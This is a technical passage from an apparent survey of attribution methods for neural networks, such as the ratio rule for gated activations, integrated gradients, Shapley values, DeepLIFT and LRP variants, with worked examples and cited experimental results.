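Tanh has no gate in its usual formula, but tanh(z)/z can serve as one. This ratio equals 1 at zero and shrinks as the curve flattens. At z = 3, gradient times input misses almost all of the output, while the ratio, held fixed and multiplied by the input, accounts for all of it. Any function with f(0) = 0 and a finite slope at zero can be written as its input times such a ratio, so the same method also covers ReLU, GELU and SiLU.

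### Finding and repairing the error in Mamba

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to Mamba, a family of sequence models that use SiLU in every block and whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The paper started from gradient times input, the basic form of LRP, and checked each component for conservation. It found violations in the SiLU activations, the state-space layer that carries information along the sequence, and a step that multiplies two signals.

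For SiLU, the violation is the excess from the previous section, z² · g′(z), multiplied by the slope of the network's output with respect to that activation. The researchers removed it by freezing the gate. Their code divides SiLU's output by its input, marks the quotient as a constant, and multiplies it by the input. This changes the backward pass but not the model's output.

To test the repairs together, they compared the summed relevance with the output score for a language model that classified film reviews and for an image model. Gradient times input violated conservation severely in both. MambaLRP largely restored it, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to biases. They also removed inputs once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and scored each method by the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On ImageNet photographs, gradient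 times input scored −0.018, about the same as a random ranking, while MambaLRP scored 4.715.

Little of this improvement came from the activation function, as the scores without each repair show.

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the repair to the product | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the repair to the state-space layer | 0.577 | 0.144 |

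In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the SiLU repair lowered the scores by only about 2%, though they call all three repairs essential. Mehri and colleagues found an even smaller effect in a vision transformer. One likely reason is that SiLU's excess never exceeds 0.44, which it reaches near z = 2.4. Another is that both rules divide a neuron's credit among its inputs in the same proportions, 3 to −2 in the example, and differ only in how much credit they send through each neuron. Freezing the gate matters for an exact total, but this evidence suggests it has little effect on which inputs rank highest.

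*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) later used the identity rule for GELU and SiLU in language models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.

### What a frozen gate leaves out

The ratio rule ignores how the inputs affect the gate. In the ReLU neuron, it assigns a contribution of 3 to the input 3, but removing that input lowers the output by only 1.

| Nonlinearity | Credit to 3 | Effect of removing 3 | Credit to −2 | Effect of removing −2 |
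|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| GELU | 2.524 | 0.887 | −1.683 | −2.155 |
| SiLU | 2.193 | 0.969 | −1.462 | −2.127 |

The frozen gate explains these differences. With GELU, the gate is 0.841 at the observed input. Removing 3 almost closes it, to 0.023, and the output is −0.046. If the gate had stayed at 0.841, the output would have been −2 × 0.841 = −1.683. Removing −2 under ReLU leaves the gate open at 1, so credit and effect agree.

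The DeepLIFT paper raises a similar objection to its own Rescale rule. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Rescale attributes the full output of 3 to x₂ and nothing to x₁, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. Gradient times input and the ratio rule give the same split. The paper proposes a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 1.5.

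One reply is that fixed credits can fully satisfy the objection only if the model behaves linearly. Ancona and colleagues found that a shallow network trained to classify film reviews behaved this way. All the methods agreed on that network, and the correlation between their credits and the effect of removing n inputs was at its maximum for almost every n.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, give a more positive reason for freezing gates. They split the derivative of each layer in a vision transformer into the transformation the layer applies to a given input and the way that transformation changes with the input. For GELU, these terms are g(z) and z · g′(z). They keep only the first because they want to explain the computation behind one prediction, and they argue that the second can amplify unstable, fine-grained noise. In a test on grids of four photographs, DAVE placed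 60% of its positive credit on the correct photograph for one model, compared with 33% for gradient times input. However, DAVE also freezes attention weights and normalisation and averages over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, so the result does not isolate the effect of freezing the activation's gate.

An earlier experiment favoured tracking the gate. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) studied a layer that divides each neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with its neighbours' activations. They compared treating the divisor as a constant with using a rule based on a Taylor expansion, which also assigns credit to the neighbours for suppressing the neuron. To test each method, they replaced the most relevant pixels with random colours and measured the area under the curve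 as the score fell, with a smaller area being better. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.1 to 35.5 when the other layers used the epsilon rule. On two sets of larger images, it helped considerably when ε was 0.01 or 1 but did worse when ε was 100.

The two kinds of layer differ in what controls the gate. In a GELU neuron, the same sum z supplies both the signal and the gate, so freezing the gate changes how much credit the inputs get but doesn't leave any of them out. In the layer that Binder and colleagues studied, a neuron's neighbours affect its output only through the divisor, so freezing the divisor gives them no credit for that neuron's output, however strongly they suppress it.

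## Averaging over a path or over orders of removal

The ratio rule works one neuron at a time. Integrated gradients and Shapley values instead treat the whole network as a single function and compare its behaviour at many points between the baseline and the input. Their contributions add up exactly under almost any nonlinearity, including sigmoid and softplus, but the two methods usually divide the total differently.

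### Averaging the gradient along a line

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient on the way. Input i contributes

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) be the network's output at point α on the line. By the chain rule, φ′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope of F in direction i at that point. The integral of φ′ from 0 to 1 is therefore the sum of the contributions. This integral also equals φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x′), the total that completeness requires.

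The output must change continuously along the line, but it may have kinks, so the argument holds for ReLU. It fails for a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1, because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump and every input gets an attribution of zero even though the output has changed.

Averaging also solves the problem of flat stretches. For the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous sections, the average slope between the baseline 0 and the input 2 is 0.5, so the input receives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

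Because the contributions add up exactly, users can express them as percentages. Sundararajan and colleagues did so for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%.

### The ratio rule as a path average

Suppose the network is a single neuron that applies f to the sum z of its inputs, and the baseline is zero. At point α the sum is αz, so every input has the slope f′(αz). The derivative of f(αz) with respect to α is z · f′(αz), which gives

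aᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ f′(αz) dα = xᵢ · (f(z) − f(0)) / z.

If f(0) = 0, this is the ratio rule. Otherwise it is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline. For the GELU neuron with inputs 3 and −2, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.841, and the contributions are again 2.524 and −1.683.

The result gives the ratio rule a second justification. Integrated gradients includes the slope of GELU's gate at every point as the gate varies along the line. The average is the same as the result of freezing the gate at its observed value, even though freezing seems to ignore how the gate changes with the inputs.

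The match is exact only for a single neuron. In a deeper network, the sum entering a later neuron does not generally grow in proportion to α, and the average of a product of slopes is not the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation that replaces the path with one step per nonlinearity, which is consistent with the similar attributions they measured for the two methods.

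### Splitting GELU in a language model

A transformer's feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, but attention has already mixed information from other tokens into that vector. The sum that enters each GELU therefore has a part from every token. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients with a zero baseline to divide GELU's output among these parts and the bias. The paper computes the integral numerically, but the formula above gives the same answer with one division, since each part's share is the part times GELU(z)/z.

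They combined this step with earlier decompositions of attention, residual connections and layer normalisation. The output vector of a whole layer then exactly equals the sum of one vector per input token and a bias vector. The lengths of the token vectors form an attention map, a grid that shows how strongly each token contributes to each position. These lengths do not add up to the length of the output vector, so the map compares tokens without dividing a total among them.

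The researchers analysed 11 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict masked words, and two small models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and OPT. The texts were 992 Wikipedia excerpts and 872 sentences from film reviews. They measured a component's effect as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it, so 0 means no change. The feed-forward layers averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2.

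The feed-forward layers often strengthened links between parts of a word or of a common expression. In GPT-2's third layer, for example, they strengthened the link between "rather" and "than". In BERT-base, the strengthening had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 with how often two word fragments occur together, so co-occurrence did not explain the pattern.

Later steps undid much of the feed-forward layers' effect. In most layers, the residual connection added a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. Layer normalisation then shrank the few dimensions in which that output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalisation weights, the average effect of the feed-forward layers fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

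### Averaging over every order

For the ReLU neuron, adding 3 before −2 gives contributions of 3 and −2, while the reverse order gives 1 and 0. The average is 2 and −1. These are the Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on sharing the gains of a cooperative game. In general, input i receives

aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] · [F(x with S and i) − F(x with S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and every input outside the stated set takes its baseline value. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

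Each order starts at the baseline x′ and ends at the full input x, so the successive changes in the network's output add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging over all orders preserves this total, which proves completeness. The proof uses no calculus and therefore also applies to functions with jumps.

The table compares the two methods on the example neuron, with a baseline of zero.

| Nonlinearity | Total to divide | Integrated gradients, 3 | Integrated gradients, −2 | Shapley, 3 | Shapley, −2 |
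|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 2.524 | −1.683 | 1.941 | −1.100 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 2.193 | −1.462 | 1.914 | −1.183 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 2.285 | −1.523 | 1.360 | −0.599 |
| sigmoid | 0.231 | 0.693 | −0.462 | 0.532 | −0.301 |
| softplus | 0.620 | 1.860 | −1.240 | 1.771 | −1.151 |

Both methods are exact in every row but give different attributions, with the difference ranging from 0.09 for softplus to 1 for ReLU. Integrated gradients changes both inputs together, so under ReLU the sum stays positive and the flat part of the function has no influence. Shapley values also include the case where −2 is present alone, and adding 3 must first offset it before the output rises.

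Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example using the function from the previous section that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, as Rescale does, while Shapley values give each input 0.5, as RevealCancel does. They call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

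Their theory does not settle the choice either. Any path that moves each input steadily from its baseline value to its observed value defines a complete attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about methods that satisfy completeness and three other conditions:

- Two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.
- An input that never affects the output receives zero.
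- The attributions of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.

According to the theorem, only path methods and averages of them always meet all four conditions. Shapley values are such an average, since each order of adding inputs traces a path along the edges of a box. A later section covers an impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry condition to single out the straight line. If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the inputs have equal values and equal baselines, they should receive equal credit. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients always satisfies this. On any other path, some pair of inputs with equal values and equal baselines differs at some point along the way, and for some symmetric function the two then receive unequal credit. Shapley values also satisfy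 the condition, because they average over all orders. The condition doesn't apply to the example neuron, because 3 and −2 are different values.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, trace such differences to the terms of a Taylor expansion around the baseline. Terms that contain one input are independent effects of that input, while terms that contain several are interactions, which disappear if any of those inputs returns to its baseline value. They show that 14 attribution methods compute weighted sums of these effects and interactions, and differ in the weights.

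Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the inputs' exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of x₁²x₂. Removing one input at a time assigns the entire interaction to each input involved, so the effects do not add up to the output. Gradient times input uses only first-order terms.

The function f(z) = z³ shows how much the weights matter. Expanding the cube of the sum gives

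(x₁ + x₂)³ = x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³.

For inputs of 3 and −2, the four terms are 27, −54, 36 and −8, which add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives the input 3 its own term plus two thirds of −54 and one third of 36, for a total of 27 − 36 + 12 = 3. Shapley values split both mixed terms equally, so the same input gets 27 − 27 + 18 = 18. The input −2 then gets −2 under integrated gradients and −17 under Shapley values. With f(z) = z², the two methods agree because the only interaction is 2x₁x₂, which both split equally. They can therefore disagree only if there are terms of third order or higher.

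ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so Deng and colleagues suggest studying softplus networks instead. Even a smooth function may not equal its Taylor expansion far from the baseline. For tanh, the expansion around zero converges only for sums with absolute value below about 1.57, which excludes both 3 and −2.

Deng and colleagues tested the formulas with only first- and second-order terms on a sigmoid network that recognised handwritten digits. The average error was 0.82% for integrated gradients and 1.18% for Shapley values. However, they used a noisy copy of each input as the baseline, and a low-order expansion is more accurate over that short distance than over the distance to a blank image.

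Deng and colleagues also propose that a method should cover nearly all the terms, assign each term only to inputs that appear in it, and distribute each term completely. Six of the methods meet all three criteria, including integrated gradients, Shapley values and both DeepLIFT rules. Deng and colleagues note that meeting the criteria does not make a method ideal. Methods that meet them can still assign different values to the same input, such as 3 and 18.

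### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance, the first of the three conditions above, requires attributions to depend on the function a network computes, not on how its neurons compute it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training may reach either of two sets of weights that produce the same function, and that it is undesirable for the explanation to depend on which.

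Integrated gradients satisfies the condition because gradients are a property of the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, satisfies it too. To show that DeepLIFT and LRP do not, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

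g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner sums differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks return 0. The networks are therefore equivalent. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. With a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues report these attributions:

| Method | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
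| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

DeepLIFT goes wrong here because moving the bias changes which neuron crosses its kink. In f, the outer ReLU's sum rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale uses a slope of 0.5. x₁ then receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ receives −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. In g, the bias sits inside the first ReLU, whose sum rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2. That neuron has a slope of 2/3 and the outer one has a slope of 1, so x₁ receives 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ receives −1.

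The LRP figures come from the version in which each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs alone. If each bias keeps its own share instead, LRP assigns 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias in both networks. The results match because this version of LRP equals gradient times input for ReLU networks, and f and g have the same gradient.

Integrated gradients loses its invariance when applied to single neurons, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis, because the result depends on how the network divides its computation into neurons. This need not be a flaw for researchers studying how a particular network works internally, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants to know how a prediction depends on the inputs.

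### A product of two neurons

DeepLIFT can also lose completeness. Ancona and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that multiplies two ReLUs:

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2. In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinearity but applies the ordinary product rule to multiplication, multiplying the slope of each factor by the value of the other. With a zero baseline, x₁ receives 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 and x₂ receives 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, so each input gets credit for the entire product.

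| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated gradients avoids the double counting because both factors start at zero and grow along the line. Its split is unequal because ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the line. Shapley values give an equal split because neither factor produces any output without the other.

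The failure matters for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which multiply signals by gates at every step. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT did not give meaningful results for these networks. An exact rule for each activation function is therefore not enough, because the multiplications need their own rule.

### Cheaper approximations to Shapley values

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule applies the idea of averaging over orders inside each neuron, but with only two participants. It adds up the positive changes from the baseline to get P and the negative changes to get N. If the neuron's baseline sum is z̄, the positive group receives

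½ · [f(z̄ + P) − f(z̄)] + ½ · [f(z̄ + P + N) − f(z̄ + N)].

The first bracket is the group's effect when it comes first, and the second is its effect when it comes after the negative group. The negative group receives the rest of the change in output. Each group's credit is then divided among its members in proportion to their changes.

For the neuron that adds 3 and −2, each group has one member, so RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values, which are 2 and −1 under ReLU and 1.941 and −1.100 under GELU. With more inputs, it approximates them. The table shows a ReLU neuron that adds 2, 1 and −2.

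| Rule | 2 | 1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 1.333 | 0.667 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 1.333 | 0.833 | −1.167 |

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) orders the rules by how many groups they divide a neuron's inputs into. Rescale uses one group, RevealCancel uses two, and a finer division would use more. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that RevealCancel takes more computation than Rescale, although it needs only four values of the activation function per neuron. Both rules work neuron by neuron, so neither gives the Shapley values of a whole network.

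Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018 for LSTMs, separates a phrase chosen by the user from the rest of the input, instead of grouping inputs by sign. It divides every activation into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else. At a nonlinearity, it averages each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added. If the phrase contributed 3 to the ReLU neuron's input and the other words contributed −2, the method would assign 2 of the output to the phrase and −1 to the rest. A single run gives the contribution of a whole phrase, including interactions between its words, but each new phrase requires another run.

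### Cost and the choice of baseline

Exact Shapley values for n inputs require the output for every subset of them, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations. Sampling orders takes fewer, but one order for a 100-by-100-pixel image still takes 10,000. Kobayashi and colleagues tried three Shapley implementations, two of them based on sampling, in place of integrated gradients. On the smallest BERT model, each took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token text, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients. On ten short texts, both approaches gave similar estimates of how much each component changed the attention maps.

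For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the total of the contributions within 5% of the actual change in output, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the change in output and adding evaluations if the two differ. In the network f above, the gradient is zero for the first half of the path and constant for the second half. With only five evaluations, three fall in the second half, so the contributions are 1.8 and −0.6 instead of 1.5 and −0.5, and their total is 1.2 instead of 1.

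Adding integration steps cannot correct a poor baseline. If both baseline inputs of the ReLU neuron are 1 instead of 0, the output falls from 2 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and integrated gradients assigns 2 to the input 3 and −3 to the input −2. An input equal to its baseline always receives zero, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no attribution even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

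Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could alter an image imperceptibly until its score fell to zero, and attributions that used it as the baseline would reflect the alteration. For text they use a vector of zeros, although it corresponds to no actual word.

Another concern is that Shapley values require mixtures of the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures are so unlike the training data that the network's outputs for them are misleading. A half-dimmed photograph on the straight path may also be unlike the training data, but it keeps the relative brightness of its pixels.

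Later variants change the baseline or the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* lists methods that average over baselines from the data, blur the image progressively, or choose a path through points with small gradients. Its experiments use 200 steps and a black baseline, which it describes as standard practice.

### Smooth and non-smooth networks

The proof of completeness is the same for ReLU and GELU, but other guarantees depend on smoothness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's curvature bound limits how far complete and linear methods can differ from gradient times input. They extend their argument to ReLU networks by rounding off the corners and letting the rounding shrink. They suggest that known weaknesses of gradient times input may carry over to all complete and linear methods.

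The bound gives little support for this. If a Gaussian of width s rounds off a single ReLU, the largest curvature is 0.399/s, which grows without limit as s approaches zero. The methods also give different attributions for the example neuron under ReLU, where gradient times input gives 3 and −2, while Shapley values, which meet the same requirements, give 2 and −1.

Noise is a more practical problem, because averaging gradients along a path removes only some of their irregularity. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* measures the change in output at each step along the path and divides it among the inputs using softmax weights computed from the squared gradients. The weights sum to 1, so the contributions add up to the total change for any nonlinearity and any number of steps. Across 11 image models, its attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small input changes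 as those of the next-best method, and they located objects about 24% better. In tests that removed or restored pixels in order of attributed importance, its average lead was only 0.44%. The theoretical stability bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the kinks.

Because the softmax weights are always positive, even an input that never affects the output receives some credit. In the example neuron, both inputs have the same gradient at every point on the path, so each receives half of the output. Under ReLU, the inputs 3 and −2 each receive 0.5, although −2 lowers the sum.

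## Rules that separate positive from negative contributions

Most of the rules described so far let positive and negative contributions cancel, so the inputs of a neuron with a small output can receive large credits of opposite sign. Over many layers, these credits make attribution maps noisy. Another family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives most or all of the credit to the positive ones, which raise the neuron's sum.

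These rules come from work on ReLU networks, whose hidden activations are never negative. Each nonzero contribution to the next neuron's sum therefore has the same sign as its weight, so a rule can sort contributions by the sign of the weight. GELU and SiLU can return negative values, so with them the sign of the weight no longer determines the sign of the contribution.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

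Two early methods change how the gradient passes back through ReLU. Suppose the vector r holds the signals that reach a layer's neurons from above, W holds the layer's weights, and the diagonal matrix M has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Ordinary backpropagation passes Wᵀ M r to the layer below. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, describe the two variants as follows, where [ ]⁺ sets negative entries to zero:

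deconvolution: Wᵀ [r]⁺

guided backpropagation: Wᵀ [M r]⁺

Deconvolution passes back only positive signals, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the neuron to be active. If the output is u − v and both neurons are active, the signals reaching u and v are 1 and −1, so both methods discard the signal to v. An input that feeds only v then receives zero attribution even though it lowers the output, so neither method satisfies completeness.

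With GELU, the entries of M become derivatives, which can be negative. At z = −1 the derivative is −0.083, so a positive signal turns negative and guided backpropagation discards it.

### The z-plus, alpha-beta and gamma rules

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the z-plus rule shares a neuron's relevance R among the supporting inputs only:

Rᵢ = [wᵢxᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖxₖ]⁺ · R.

Deep Taylor Decomposition derives the z-plus rule from a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, an input at which the neuron's sum is zero. Each input's credit is its weight times its distance from the root point, so different root points give different rules. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) explains that z-plus results from reaching the root point by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights.

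For example, a neuron with input activations 3 and 2 and weights 1 and −1 again adds 3 and −2. Lowering the first activation from 3 to 2 brings the sum to zero, so the first input gets 3 − 2 = 1, the whole output. The second input is unchanged and gets 0. If the original activations are nonnegative, those at the root point are too, so a ReLU layer could produce them.

The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues keeps some negative credit. Let P be the total of the positive contributions, N the total size of the negative ones, and [u]⁻ = max(−u, 0). Then

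Rᵢ = (α · [wᵢxᵢ]⁺ / P − β · [wᵢxᵢ]⁻ / N) · R, with α − β = 1.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives z-plus. A bias counts towards P or N and keeps its share.

The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance in the usual proportions. It equals the basic LRP rule for γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, uses γ = 0.25 to reduce pixel noise, although this introduces a bias towards positive contributions.

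The table applies these rules to the ReLU neuron with activations 3 and 2.

| Rule | Credit to the supporting input | Credit to the opposing input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | 3 | −2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to the output, 1. But the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. If all of them are positive, the rule with α = 2 distributes twice the neuron's relevance. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) avoid this by letting α and β vary between neurons.

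### What goes wrong with GELU and SiLU

*Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) calculates that GELU falls as low as −0.170 and SiLU as low as −0.278 (near z = −1.28). The next layer therefore receives some negative inputs, so a positive weight no longer guarantees a positive contribution.

Suppose a neuron receives activations of −0.15 and −0.10 with weights of −20 and 20. The contributions are again 3 and −2. The gamma rule with γ = 1 doubles the positive weight, so the contributions become 3 and −4, which sum to −1. The supporting input then gets −3 times the neuron's relevance, and the opposing input gets 4 times. With γ = 0.5, the adjusted sum is zero, so the rule divides by zero.

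Sorting by the sign of each product wᵢxᵢ fixes this, but not the problem with negative outputs. The GELU neuron with inputs 2 and −3 returns −0.159, because −3 outweighs 2. The z-plus rule assigns all of the −0.159 to the input 2, even though that input raised the sum. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule gives the inputs 2 and −3 credits of −0.317 and 0.159, the opposite signs from the ratio rule's 0.317 and −0.476.

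A neuron with a negative sum may also have no positive contributions, in which case z-plus has no inputs to assign its relevance to. This problem doesn't arise in a ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative sum has no relevance to pass on. Gibaru and Nyiri found that z-plus loses part of the output of ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be positive or negative, and this problem may be the reason.

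### Workarounds

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, divide the relevance among only the inputs whose product with the weight is not negative. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, use the same filter and describe LRP as incompatible with functions like GELU. That is true of z-plus but not of LRP as a whole, since the basic rule works for any activation that passes through the origin. The filter also does not solve the second difficulty, because the input 2 still receives the whole −0.159.

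*Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) handles both difficulties with a generalised gamma rule, originally for leaky ReLU. The rule boosts contributions with the same sign as the neuron's sum. For the GELU neuron with γ = 1, −3 counts as −6, so the adjusted sum is −4. The credits are 0.079 for the input 2 and −0.238 for the input −3. They have the right signs and add up to −0.159.

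The rule requires f(0) = 0, as *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) states. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which applies the rule to image networks with a modified GELU, also assumes that the activation preserves the sign of its input. GELU, SiLU and tanh meet both conditions, while sigmoid and softplus meet neither.

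*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) instead divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions. For contributions of −3, 2, 1 and −1, the shares are −0.43, 0.29, 0.14 and −0.14. Each share has the same sign as its input's effect on the sum, but the shares add up to −0.14 instead of 1, so the rule does not satisfy conservation.

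Gibaru and Nyiri's version sets the weights by activity, so a more active neuron sends more of its relevance to supporting inputs. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it conserved the output and scored highest on faithfulness among the rules they tested.

Some evidence suggests that rules should not ignore the sign of negative activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, in a SiLU language model, flipping the sign of selected neurons' negative outputs did more damage than setting them to zero.

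### Why many of these maps ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues found a problem that affects even ReLU networks. Under z-plus, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The map at the bottom then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its scale changes.

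For example, suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 25% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 75 to 25 after one layer and 50.05 to 49.95 after ten. Starting on the right gives the mirror image, so after ten layers the two maps are almost identical. With shares of 150% and −50%, which also add up to 100%, the difference between the neurons would instead double at every layer. Negative shares can therefore preserve information about where the relevance started, but they can also amplify it into noise. This fits Sixt and colleagues' observation that the alpha-beta rule stops converging for large enough α and β but then produces noisy maps.

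The methods were tested on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, with 200 images per network. One test explained a random class instead of the correct one. The converging methods produced almost the same map for both classes, with a structural similarity close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Another test replaced the weights with random values, starting from the last layer, and separated the same two groups.

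A third test replaced the relevance in a late layer with two random vectors and passed both backward. For every method except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, the two results aligned to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although α = 5 with β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution also failed, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they clip the signal at every layer.

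The basic LRP rule avoids this convergence because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. DeepLIFT avoids it because negative weights let positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the problem because they do not modify the backward pass. Using the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers made VGG-16 maps respond to the last layers, but mainly by rescaling whole areas of the image.

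The proof is for ReLU networks, but the argument seems to extend to linear layers in GELU networks, because Chefer and colleagues' filter also produces non-negative shares. Their full method multiplies relevance by the gradients of the attention weights, so information about the class can also enter the attribution through those gradients.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants scored poorly in tests that randomise the network's weights, but clearly beat gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred parts of the image. They give two reasons for distrusting the randomisation scores.

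The test favours methods with noisy gradients, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no structural similarity and so score well. Randomising the last layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers of VGG-16 do not respond to the surface of a lake, it should stay irrelevant whatever the later layers compute. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry so much of the signal that class scores before and after randomising a layer remained correlated.

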